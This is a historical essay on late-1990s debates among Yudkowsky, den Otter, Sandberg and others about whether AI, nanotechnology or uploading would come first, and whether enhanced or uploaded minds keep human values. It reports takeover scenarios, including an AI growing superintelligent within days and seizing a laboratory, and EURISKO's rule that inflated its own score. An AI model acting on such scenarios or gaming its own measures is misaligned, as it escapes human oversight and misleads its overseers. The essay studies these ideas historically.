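He needed this assumption because one technology could make others possible sooner. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied to den Otter, who had quoted him as expecting almost everything Drexler described within a year of the first working nanotechnology. Uploading might then become possible decades before its CRNS date. The CRNS dates therefore show how far away each technology seemed in 2000, not when Yudkowsky expected it to arrive.

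| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, possibly earlier |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link the mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children begin contributing to research | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

On this list, even without nanotechnology, the altered adults arrive five years before AI, and the headbands arrive at the same time as AI. Yudkowsky thought the altered adults might learn to notice when they were rationalizing, perhaps by watching images of their own brain activity, and so be harder to corrupt. He did not expect this alone to make them superhuman. The headbands are harder to dismiss, because they were his version of the close link between person and computer that Vinge had hoped for. By his figures, AI would arrive before them only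 if people made a special effort to speed it up.

He admitted that he was "skipping over a lot of stuff", including where the dates came from, but he explained two of them. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* in 1995. He adjusted this for other experts' guesses and later progress, and gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2012. His own estimate in July 1999 had still been 2015, but reports of breakthroughs and large investments persuaded him to move it to 2010 or earlier.

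For uploading, Yudkowsky cited Merkle's paper on mapping the brain, which he summarized as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". But Merkle had expected a complete map to become feasible between 1999 and 2009. Yudkowsky may have added another thirty years for turning the map into a working mind, which would be reasonable, but if so, the 2040 date was largely his own guess.

### Nanotechnology as a deadline

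Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology because he thought it would lead to a war that could kill everyone. *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already predicted a "major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. The Plan argues that nuclear weapons have built-in features that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. Several powerful organizations would race to develop such weapons, and whoever succeeded would use them at once for blackmail or attack. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the stages of this process hard to imagine.

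Yudkowsky's method for choosing between actions was to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. In one of his examples, one action leads to a nanotechnology war with a probability of 30 percent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 percent. Another action lowers the probability of war to 20 percent and of the Singularity to 45 percent. If the Singularity is worth 100 points and the war is worth −100, the first action scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the second scores 45 − 20 = 25, so the second is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. He said he never did the arithmetic himself, because rough comparisons were enough.

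He used this reasoning to turn the CRNS dates into a plan. At the current rate, nanotechnology would arrive in 2010 and AI in 2020, so the war would probably come before AI. Somebody therefore had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. Uploading would have to come forward by thirty, which he considered "basically impossible". He called 2010 "the probable deadline" for AI, not its most likely date, and preferred 2005 for safety. He also advised against sabotaging other routes, because he thought nobody was in a position to be picky about what kind of Singularity came first.

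To meet the deadline, Yudkowsky planned to begin with a new programming language and a basic AI for programmers. He expected the AI to do something impressive after two or three years and to have a substantial number of users after four. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". The remaining six years were for the AI to learn to rewrite its own code, become a seed AI and run on a rented supercomputer.

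The schedule was ambitious and unstable. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, had hoped to run a test in July 2007 using the world's spare computing power for a day. By January he had dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet, mainly because it would provoke public opposition. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the Plan that much of it was obsolete. He now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources, and kept the Plan as a fallback.

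Hardware was another problem. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every eighteen months, a project finished in 2010 has about a hundredth of the power it would have in 2020. Better software might make up the difference, but Yudkowsky did not know whether it would. In 1998 he had written that even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain. More funding can speed up the programming, but it cannot easily make the computers of 2020 available in 2010.

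If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted people to have designs ready for self-sufficient space settlements and for a seed AI that would make up for its lack of insight by using the much faster computers nanotechnology would allow. He based his hopes for this crude AI partly on chess. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and so had won despite being about a billionth as smart. IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second. A larger problem with the comparison is that a chess program searches among legal moves, while nobody had listed the possible ways to build a better mind.

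Small errors in the dates would not have undermined the plan. Nanotechnology could have arrived five years later than he expected and still have come before AI, if AI kept progressing at the same rate. But he would have had no reason to hurry if nanotechnology was several decades away, and his estimate of when it would arrive came mainly from Drexler, who had invented the idea.

### Lenat's EURISKO

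Yudkowsky's best evidence that a machine could improve itself was EURISKO, Lenat's self-rewriting program. It tried a rule of thumb, recorded how useful the results were, and then changed the rule or invented related ones. One rule might be to look at extreme cases, which EURISKO could apply to a set of numbers, a circuit or another rule.

EURISKO's most famous success was in a science-fiction war game in which players designed fleets of ships on a fixed budget. In 1981 it fought simulated battles each night, and in the morning Lenat reviewed the results and removed the bad ideas. Together they settled on a large fleet of slow, heavily armed ships, which won a national tournament. The organizers changed the rules the next year, and a new EURISKO fleet won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first victory and the program 40 percent, and thought neither could have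 won alone. The result is therefore at least as good an example of a person and a computer working together as of a machine working alone.

Yudkowsky called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI and the only real attempt anyone had made to design a whole mind. He found this "oddly comforting", since it meant that AI had no long history of failure, only one attempt that "did pretty well". The same history could make someone less confident, because one promising program is very little evidence. Lenat had also not released its code, so other researchers could not check how much of the success was his rather than the program's.

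EURISKO also could not program new domains for itself, which was the weakness that mattered most to the argument. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this its "great acknowledged lack". Lenat had to describe the ships, their weapons and the rules of battle before the program could design a fleet. One of its rules raised its own score by adding its name to the list of those that had produced valuable discoveries. Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter millions of common-sense facts by hand.

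### Sandberg's objections

A year before the Plan, on January 6, 1999, Anders Sandberg challenged several of its assumptions in a reply to Billy Brown on the Extropians list. Brown expected powerful hardware to be available several years before anyone could write the software for a human-level AI. He thought the first self-improving AI of the kind Yudkowsky wanted to build would then have so much spare computing power that it could become superintelligent within days, and a few hours later use someone's automated laboratory to build nanotechnology. Sandberg thought this sounded like "a Hollywood meme".

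Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that software would be harder than hardware. Sandberg's best objection was that the AI would then face a hard problem too, because improving its own software would take many years of work by people with different skills and points of view. If the first AI's software is hard to write, the AI may have faster computers when it arrives, but that difficulty is also a reason to expect the software to be hard to improve.

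Estimates of how long self-improvement would take varied widely. Yudkowsky expected milliseconds, but said "hours or days" because people used to human timescales would otherwise think he was exaggerating. He added that centuries were equally plausible if the AI met a bottleneck. Brown corrected him with a rough calculation. An AI that ran a hundred times faster because of its hardware, and programmed a hundred times faster because of its design, would work 10,000 times as fast as a person. A programming job that took a person a year would still take the AI about 53 minutes.

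Even this speed would help little if the work grew harder too quickly. Sandberg asked whether making an AI twice as intelligent would take the same effort as before, twice the effort, or the square of it. Finney (1999) thought the last was plausible, because finding a solution means searching a tree of possibilities that keeps branching. Suppose each AI is twice as productive as the one before. If every doubling of intelligence takes the same effort, the time between doublings halves. If the effort also doubles, the time stays constant. If the effort quadruples, the time doubles, so if the first step took one year, the eleventh would take more than a thousand.

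Yudkowsky answered that the AI would search selectively and so would not need exponential amounts of computing power. In chess, for example, a player usually has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks them all needs about 35 times as much computing to look one turn further ahead. A program that considers only the three best moves needs three times as much. But it would still need about 59,000 times as much to look ten turns further, so selective search makes the exponential growth slower but does not eliminate it.

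Yudkowsky and Sandberg also argued about whether intelligence could replace experience. Yudkowsky asked how long it would take a modern person, sent back a hundred thousand years, to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. "Skill is a poor substitute for smartness", he wrote. Sandberg replied that he would have trouble building a steam engine, and that if he succeeded, it would be because he already knew how one worked. He asked whether Yudkowsky would find more food on a desert island than a stupid survivalist. Yudkowsky had said that an AI could look up whatever it didn't know on the internet, and Sandberg then asked how an AI with no body and no scientific training would design a good robot. Lenat's experience with EURISKO supports Sandberg here, though an AI that could read well would be much less limited than EURISKO was.

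Sandberg also doubted that the first AI would be alone. He expected similar AIs to be growing in laboratories around the world, and simpler programs to be guarding computer networks against intruders. Yudkowsky answered that "in a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins." Sandberg replied that no crystal can grow in a solution already full of small ones. Which analogy fits depends on whether one project can get far enough ahead of the others, and neither man had evidence about that.

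Most of these objections concern what an AI would do after it existed, so they do not show that enhanced people would come first. The difficulty of the software does affect the order, because it would delay AI and give enhancement more time. Brown accepted this, telling Sandberg that the sudden rise of an AI like Yudkowsky's was neither inevitable nor even the most likely outcome, and that it required, among other things, that human enhancement had not yet made much progress.

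In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later put Sandberg's question about effort at the center of the subject. He identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also agreed with Sandberg that hardly anyone had tried to analyze Good's argument formally. The speed Yudkowsky expected in 1999 was therefore a guess about a quantity nobody had measured.

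### Moravec's reason for expecting machines

Hans Moravec expected machines to come first because computing power was growing steadily, and his argument did not require an AI that redesigned itself. In a 1998 article he compared the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's nervous tissue, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

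Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which predicted superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He thought neuroscience could help programmers write the software by showing how the brain learns. On this view, research on the brain would speed up AI as well as enhancement.

The hardware argument has an advantage over Yudkowsky's because it relied on a trend anyone could check, not on one brilliant program. But faster computers would also improve interfaces and brain scans, so the trend by itself favors neither route. Moravec had another reason for preferring machines. In *Mind Children* he called a genetically engineered superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot", because its builders could use only the proteins that DNA can specify. This might limit how far enhanced people could eventually go, but it would not stop them from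 reaching superhuman intelligence before machines did.

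## The July 1999 dispute on the Extropians mailing list

Sandberg and Yudkowsky had argued in January about how quickly an AI would improve itself. In July other members of the Extropians list argued with Yudkowsky about whether anyone should build one. The thread, titled "IA vs. AI", ran for about two weeks, and his main opponent was den Otter.

Den Otter and Yudkowsky had already clashed in March. Den Otter said that any superintelligence other than himself would be an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Yudkowsky answered that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all sabotage one another. He added that if only one person could win, den Otter's chance was one in six billion, and at most one in a hundred even on generous assumptions.

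### Den Otter's plan

On July 22 den Otter proposed that researchers concentrate on uploading and, once it worked, upload everyone involved in the project simultaneously, so that nobody got ahead. That way, he wrote, at least some people would have "a fighting chance to become posthuman". He thought that several new superintelligences of equal power would probably compromise, though they might fight. In the meantime, he said, people should discourage AI. Billy Brown replied the same day.

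Den Otter called it "reckless to the point of being suicidal" to create an AI and hope it would be kind. He was surprised that so many fierce individualists were eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine.

The next day Hughes (1999), writing from paul@i2.to, retitled the thread *IA vs. AI was*. He agreed with den Otter and complained that the two of them seemed to be in the minority. He wrote that this issue had alienated him from the movement more than any other. He had little regard for Moravec or the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom most people on the list treated as heroes, and he doubted that many AI researchers had people's best interests in mind. Yudkowsky told Hughes to include him in that doubt, since he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity.

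Hughes based his claim on an impression rather than a count. Brown recommended brain interfaces in the same discussion, and Max More, who joined it on July 28, also preferred amplification. Even Yudkowsky said he was "real big on IA" and offered to contribute advice and brain scans to anyone who started a project. He objected to uploading as a first step and to slowing AI down to allow time for it.

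### Whether anyone could keep the uploads level

Yudkowsky first objected that the wait would be too long. At the time, he expected nanotechnology in 2015 and widespread uploading in 2060. To upload everyone together, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnology war for 45 years, hold back AI for 40 and stop anyone from uploading early for 20.

Den Otter said he needed only enough time for the first wave, which meant preventing war for 25 years and AI for 20. He thought this would be very hard but possible. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, plenty of time to wipe out civilization if nanotechnology was as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky therefore had to change the order of events too, but by five years instead of 25.

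Another problem was keeping any participant from getting ahead of the others. In June Yudkowsky had written that whoever uploaded the first human could produce a Singularity just by speeding that person up. A participant who started an hour before the others and ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain would have nearly six weeks of thinking time before anyone else woke up. Den Otter wanted a good security system to prevent this, but its operators would have the best opportunity to cheat.

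Den Otter's safety tests would make the problem worse, because each successful test on a human would create an upload before the official start. He planned to upload animals first and then people who did not grasp what uploading would let them do. On August 1 he suggested to Yudkowsky that serious gamers would line up for the "ultimate game". He could only hope that none of these people worked out how to use their advantage.

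Yudkowsky said there was zero chance of uploading six million people at once and then keeping them equally intelligent as they improved. Den Otter replied that so many people were unlikely to volunteer. He thought AIs without consciousness might keep a smaller group equally intelligent for a while, but conceded that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself".

The two men came closest to agreement in December. Yudkowsky offered to start all the uploads at the same moment and walk away, to serve as a judge who would not be upgraded himself, or to write an AI that would do the judge's job. Den Otter replied that this still required trust, because Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the AI's code, but he welcomed the idea of a specialized AI as a compromise. Under that compromise, the opponents of AI would have needed a trustworthy AI before they could begin.

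### Careful projects against reckless ones

On July 25 Yudkowsky argued that every condition den Otter added to his project would put it further behind. He said that a group that meant to upload only its own members could not easily rely on open-source volunteers or charitable foundations, and that a "reckless researcher" who accepted no such limits would finish long before the group did.

Den Otter answered that he was not excluding anyone and would accept 6,000 participants as readily as six. He compared Yudkowsky to someone punching holes in a sinking ship when he should be building a life raft. Yudkowsky liked the comparison and said he thought humanity would sink whatever anyone did. He said people should punch the holes and hope they could breathe water, and Den Otter advised him to grow some gills first.

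The argument about recklessness counts against any careful project, including a careful attempt to build AI. A programmer who spends five years making an AI safe can lose to one who skips that work. This did not trouble Yudkowsky in 1999, because he considered restraints on an AI's behavior unnecessary.

### Whether to slow AI down

Den Otter wanted to hold back faster competitors. He remarked, with a winking smiley, that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI would not be hard. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but thought this would only delay AI by a few years. He compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out its tires. He added that shooting him would harm amplification more than AI, because he had also written a guide to enhancing human intelligence.

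Yudkowsky argued more generally that a delay might make uploading more likely relative to AI, but would increase the chance of destruction by much more. For example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI comes first, a 1 percent chance that uploading does and a 69 percent chance of a devastating war, and that a campaign against AI changes these to 20, 3 and 77 percent. The campaign triples the chance of success for someone who would accept only uploading, but lowers it from 31 to 23 percent for someone who, like Yudkowsky, would accept either. As he told den Otter, "my success counts as your failure but your success counts as my success."

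Den Otter added that if death was the most likely outcome, an extra decade was better than nothing. Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years, based on 50,000 years at an average population of 100 million. Another ten years for six billion people would add 60 billion person-years, or about 1 percent. But den Otter was thinking mainly of himself, and ten years is a large part of what any living person has left.

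The case for slowing AI also depended on other technologies being less deadly. Den Otter observed that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the technology appeared, and that most people would probably survive one. He thought people could fight self-replicating nanotechnology with defensive machines or escape into space, but that a malevolent AI would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons were a poor precedent. Only two nations had enough of them to damage the planet, and they had built their arsenals gradually, so each could always retaliate. With advanced nanotechnology, one man in a laboratory might produce a complete arsenal within hours, and no balance of power would restrain him. Yudkowsky considered AI equally destructive as a weapon, but thought an AI could at least have a conscience.

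More agreed with den Otter about the route but not about the reasons. He rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would see uplifted humans as rivals, saying this would be like parents keeping their children ignorant so that they could not compete. But he thought some superintelligences might be hostile, so he agreed that people should face them "from a position of strength". He was unsure how much anyone could influence the relative pace of the two kinds of research. Den Otter replied that there was nothing to lose by trying, but Yudkowsky thought that trying could lose time.

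The dispute was still going on in September. Yudkowsky warned that efforts to curb AI could force projects into secrecy, where the public could not supervise them or correct their errors. Den Otter admitted that if he and Yudkowsky sabotaged each other's work, everyone would probably be killed, but he thought the same would happen if he left Yudkowsky alone.

### Ten times better

In his message of July 25, Yudkowsky also compared the odds. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion, which is six places divided among six billion people. He called 1 percent an "extremely optimistic" estimate of that chance, and 10 percent an "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent. He concluded that concentrating on AI was ten times better.

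Hughes accepted the first two figures, but asked Yudkowsky how likely benevolence was and why. Yudkowsky said 50 percent, because the evidence conflicted so much that he might as well flip a coin. He later added that his estimate was 10 percent on some days and 70 percent on others. By his method, a 50 percent chance would make AI fifty times better.

Den Otter objected to the limit of six. He thought that at least 99.99 percent of the world's population lacked the vision to take part, which would leave no more than 600,000 candidates. If 6,000 of them could upload together, each would have a chance of at least 1 percent, and more if fewer people applied. He then gave survival figures of his own, which measured something else:

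| Estimate | Whose | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | Yudkowsky | Den Otter is among the first six uploads, if everyone has an equal chance |
| 1 percent | Yudkowsky | The same, on extremely optimistic assumptions |
| 10 percent | Yudkowsky | AIs are benevolent, on extremely pessimistic assumptions |
| 50 percent | Yudkowsky | AIs are benevolent, by his own estimate |
| More than 10 percent | Den Otter | Any given person survives under the mass-upload plan |
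| Up to 50 percent | Den Otter | A participant survives under that plan |

Yudkowsky's ratio compares the chance of getting a place in the first group with the chance that a machine will behave well. Someone could get a place and still die in the process, or not get one and be rescued by friendly uploads. A benevolent AI would help no one if a war came first.

Den Otter reached his figures by considering two cases. If uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect everyone else, and the others would probably not risk a deadly fight over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He therefore treated Yudkowsky's 10 percent as a minimum. But this reasoning applies only once the mass upload has happened. Den Otter said that his figures depended on how fast AI and nanotechnology developed, but he didn't explain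 how he had allowed for this. Yudkowsky also raised this objection, saying that a plan needs a good chance of happening as well as a good result.

It would be fairer to compare the plans by how likely each is to leave a person alive. On August 1 Yudkowsky put his chance of building AI before nanotechnology at between 30 and 40 percent. If it was 30 percent, and AI had a 10 percent chance of being benevolent, the AI plan would have a 3 percent chance of saving people. With his own estimate of a 50 percent chance of benevolence, that would rise to 15 percent.

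Suppose that a mass upload would give participants a 50 percent chance of survival and everyone else 10 percent. If an AI plan offered a 3 percent chance of survival, den Otter's project would match it for participants if it had a 6 percent chance of finishing in time, and for everyone else if it had a 30 percent chance. If the AI plan offered 15 percent, the project would need a 30 percent chance to match it for participants, and everyone else would be better off with AI even if the project was certain to succeed. Yudkowsky thought the project's chance was close to zero. On his own estimates, that gave him good reason to prefer AI, but the ratio of 10 to 1 did not.

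If both technologies are equally likely to arrive in time, his ratio wrongly favors AI. He had argued in March that if AIs were hostile, superintelligences that began as humans would almost certainly be hostile too. If both kinds therefore have the same 10 percent chance of being benevolent, Den Otter survives in that 10 percent of cases whichever comes first. If uploads come first, he also has a 1 percent chance of being one of them in the other 90 percent, which brings his total chance of survival to 10.9 percent, slightly better than with AI. The whole advantage of AI in these numbers comes from its arriving sooner.

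The two men also valued survival differently. In January 2000 den Otter accepted, for the sake of discussion, a 50 percent chance of surviving the arrival of AI, but told Yudkowsky that the chance of paradise was only 25 percent. He argued that an AI might spare people and later torture them or abandon them in a simulation, whereas an upload who won would be free.

### What each man would have had to concede

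Yudkowsky favored AI because he expected it to come before uploading. If the order were reversed, he wrote, he would be "a big uploading fan". Den Otter could have won the argument only if Yudkowsky had conceded that uploading could come before both AI and a nanotechnology war.

Den Otter's reply to Yudkowsky on August 5 pointed to a weakness in that order. If uploading followed within a year of nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky's forecast seemed to imply, it could arrive in 2016, four years before AI. But the weapons would arrive at the same time, so Yudkowsky would have had to believe that people could survive them long enough to upload. Even then, he would have had no reason to insist on uploading everyone at once unless he also accepted that somebody could enforce it.

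To win the argument, Yudkowsky needed den Otter to concede that a war was likely to come before uploading and leave no survivors. Den Otter had already said that people should turn to AI only after everything else had failed, which on Yudkowsky's forecast would be too late. Den Otter would also have had to accept life under a benevolent AI as a success. But in March he had written that he would rather have no Singularity than be at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and no forecast about dates could change that preference.

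## Whether minds that began as human keep human values

Den Otter wanted to become superhuman before anyone built an AI because he regarded every superintelligence except himself as a threat. A less selfish argument for the human route is that a mind that begins as a person already has human motives, so nobody has to work out what those motives are and write them into a program.

Chalmers argued in 2010 that enhanced or emulated people would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Those values are imperfect, but people at least understand the imperfections. The designers of any other AI would have to choose its values, and a sensible choice could still end badly. For example, an AI designed to make people's wishes come true might change the wishes. If an AI valued science but was neutral about human survival, people could not expect to survive in the long run. An uploaded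 biologist would value science too, but she would also love her children and hate the idea of mass murder without a programmer having to specify either value.

Chalmers expected some differences in values from the start, since an upload that wanted to survive might care more about other uploads than about people with bodies. He thought humans had good self-interested reasons to favor the human route, but he was less sure that it was morally better than creating a superior species.

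### Selfishness, altruism and trade

In July 1999 den Otter did not expect human motives to last in any superintelligence, including an uploaded one. He thought altruism and honor had evolved because people are weak and have to cooperate, and that a mind that needed nobody would discard them. On August 1 he roughly calculated the value of other minds to a superintelligence. He put it at zero to begin with, because a superintelligence could build more computing hardware when it ran into an obstacle and could remove its desire for company. Other minds might also have hostile goals and would use up resources, which made their value negative, so he concluded that a rational superintelligence would limit their number.

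Max More disagreed because he thought that omnipotence was a religious fantasy and that even extremely powerful beings would gain from cooperation and exchange. He saw uploaded humans as simply more people to trade with.

More's argument is good when applied to minds of similar power, but much weaker when applied to a superintelligence and ordinary people. Suppose a farmer grows $10 worth of food a day on land where machines could produce $1,000 worth of goods. A superintelligence that has to leave her the land may still gain by buying her food. But it would gain much more by taking the land, and the argument gives it no reason to leave the land to her.

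Yudkowsky agreed with den Otter that a superintelligence would not need peers, and also expected it to lose love and honor. But he denied that it would be selfish. "Altruism is the default state of intelligence", he wrote, and by altruism he meant doing what is right, not feeling sympathy. He thought selfishness was a complicated emotion that evolution had built into the brain, so an AI would lack it unless someone added it. He had also never heard a rational reason for a mind to treat itself as more important than every other mind, as a selfish one does.

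Yudkowsky did not claim to know what was right. He served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and was willing to let the first superintelligence decide what that was, even if it decided to replace humanity. He admitted that the evidence about superintelligences' motives was confusing, because a greedy one from an older civilization should already have consumed the Earth, and a helpful one should have come to help.

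Yudkowsky and den Otter disagreed about what a superintelligence would want, but both thought that reason would strongly shape its motives, whatever its origin. On that view, starting from a human mind is much less valuable. Yudkowsky asked den Otter why he should care whether a mind had started as den Otter or as Bill Gates if every mind ended up in exactly the same selfish state. Den Otter had already said that he had changed greatly since he was two or twelve and still considered himself the same person. That might comfort someone who hopes to be the upload, but it doesn't help everyone else, who need the upload to keep caring about them.

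### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky later rejected his belief in default altruism and described the change in a series of autobiographical posts. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 1997 he had expected any superintelligence to do what was right automatically. He wrote that his mistake was to assume without justification that "right" meant the same as "universally compelling argument". If some possible mind can understand a moral argument perfectly and remain unmoved, intelligence alone does not make a mind good.

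He came to this view gradually. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he began working seriously on how to give an AI a morality in about 2000, at first as a precaution. As he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his old view collapsed while he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome. The effect had no mind, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it pushed the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process, and realized that someone could build one to steer toward any outcome.

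He then re-examined his 1997 design for an AI's goals and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores with no use. This is roughly what one might expect from a machine that prepares to do the right thing but never finds out what that is.

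This change strengthens the case for starting with humans. If intelligence supplied good values, an AI would acquire them anyway, and a human brain would only add complications. If it does not, the values have to come from somewhere else, and people already have them. Yudkowsky did not switch to that route as a result. In December 2002 he said that he would gladly share his ideas for enhancing people with anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year on it, but that humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects.

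Chalmers connected the question to the disagreement between David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who held that full rationality brings morality with it. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but was not certain. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion", though a very intelligent mind might then reject the values its makers had given it.

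Hume's view also makes it more important that an upload keeps its values, because greater intelligence would not restore any that it lost. A commenter called Roko, replying to Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that an agent built to maximize a fixed measure of success will not knowingly change that measure, but he saw no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become such agents. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not such agents. A human-derived mind therefore probably starts with better values than a carelessly designed AI, but it may hold them less firmly because it has no single written goal to protect.

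### Human motives with more power

An upload that kept its human values perfectly could still be dangerous. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that emulations "have our values", but added that this had downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers. Vinge had a similar worry about amplified individuals, who he thought would form a "sinister elite".

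Some laboratory evidence suggests that power makes people behave worse. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers received. A leader could take more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power.

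The leaders played for small sums over a short time, and their followers could leave the laboratory afterwards, so the experiment cannot show what someone would do with power over the whole world. It does weaken the case for enhancing only people of good character as a safeguard, because their behavior before enhancement might not predict their behavior after it.

Evidence on intelligence is more encouraging. Garett Jones found in 2008 that students in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, so Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested the effect more directly in 2019. They separated people into high and low scorers on a reasoning test, then had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. In the main game, two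 players each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a three-quarters chance of another.

Both groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then became almost universal among the high scorers and declined among the low scorers. A game lasted four rounds on average, which shows why patience paid:

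- Two players who always cooperated could each expect 4 × 48 = 192 points.
- A player who cheated from the start, and whose partner cheated in every later round, could expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125.
- A player who always cheated a partner who never retaliated could expect 4 × 50 = 200.

The high scorers seem to have been better at applying a strategy that served their own interest. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the two groups no longer differed. This supports More's view for a society in which many enhanced people can punish one another. It gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind to people who cannot retaliate, because its position would be the one worth 200 points. The participants were all within the normal human range of intelligence, and the experiment did not make anyone more intelligent.

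### Fellow-feeling after great change

Vinge thought that even the best outcome might not preserve human sympathies. In the outcome he imagined, people would become their own successors, remember where they came from, and be good to those who stayed behind. If they also lived forever, their minds would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. When such a mind had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

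Vinge imagined strongly superhuman minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and whose sense of self would grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought notions of good and evil were based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds joined by slow communication, and so might not fit this new world. He reassured readers that much of what people value need never be lost, giving knowledge, memory and thought as examples, but he did not mention affection.

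Vinge asked whether the sympathy would disappear but did not prove that it would. Adults usually care a great deal about newborn babies despite having little in common with them, partly because evolution gave adults brains that respond to babies. An upload could edit that response out. So growing wiser need not end sympathy, but whether sympathy survives would depend on which parts of the mind the upload kept.

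Uploads might also have to keep their human values for a very long time. Salamon thought uploads could help make AI safe because they could think faster than their rivals. If a country four years ahead ran its uploads at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of their own time to design precautions. Vinge expected a mind to become repetitive over such a span unless it grew. The uploads would have to remain loyal throughout to people outside who seemed almost motionless to them.

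### Brains under redesign

Yudkowsky objected in 1999 that human minds are "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes" and that an upgraded upload ran a far higher risk of destructive insanity than an AI did. He would trust an AI over an upload and, even from a purely selfish standpoint, over himself. He argued that whatever den Otter wanted to preserve had a better chance of surviving in a clean, elegant AI, though he thought both chances were zero and called the AI's "a more plausible zero".

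The objection does not apply to an upload that engineers only run faster, because its design stays the same. Salamon also considered larger changes. She compared the brain to badly organized computer code and warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". But she thought people could still find improvements by trying variations, as evolution does.

Patients with deep brain stimulation provide some evidence about the effects of small changes to a working brain. Surgeons implant electrodes to send electrical pulses to a particular region, most often to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. In a study published in 2015, C. J. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients and their caregivers before the operation and for up to a year afterwards. About 22 percent of the patients noticed a change in their own personality, while 44 percent of the caregivers noticed a change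 in the patient's. If the caregivers were right, some patients changed without knowing it, so an upload's assurance that it still felt like itself would be weak evidence that it hadn't changed.

In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash after surgery for deep brain stimulation and lost it whenever the stimulation stopped. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Parkinson's patient who became manic and ran up debts when his stimulator was on but was bedridden when it was off. Doctors switched it off so that he could make a competent decision, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He knowingly accepted impaired judgment in order to move, and an upload might accept a similar trade for greater intelligence.

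Such changes may be less common than these cases suggest. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found few original studies to support the claim that stimulation changes personality or identity. It is also hard to know what caused a change, because Parkinson's disease itself affects personality and doctors usually reduce patients' medication after surgery. The evidence shows that altering a small part of the brain can sometimes change what a person wants, but not what would happen if engineers redesigned someone's whole brain, or whether any damage could be corrected.

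The values of designed minds can drift too. Chalmers noted that an AI that wanted its successors to share its values might have to build one during a crisis, without time to get the values right. The language models that people eventually built also differ from the clean program that Yudkowsky had compared with a brain. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so one could argue that they too begin with something like human values.

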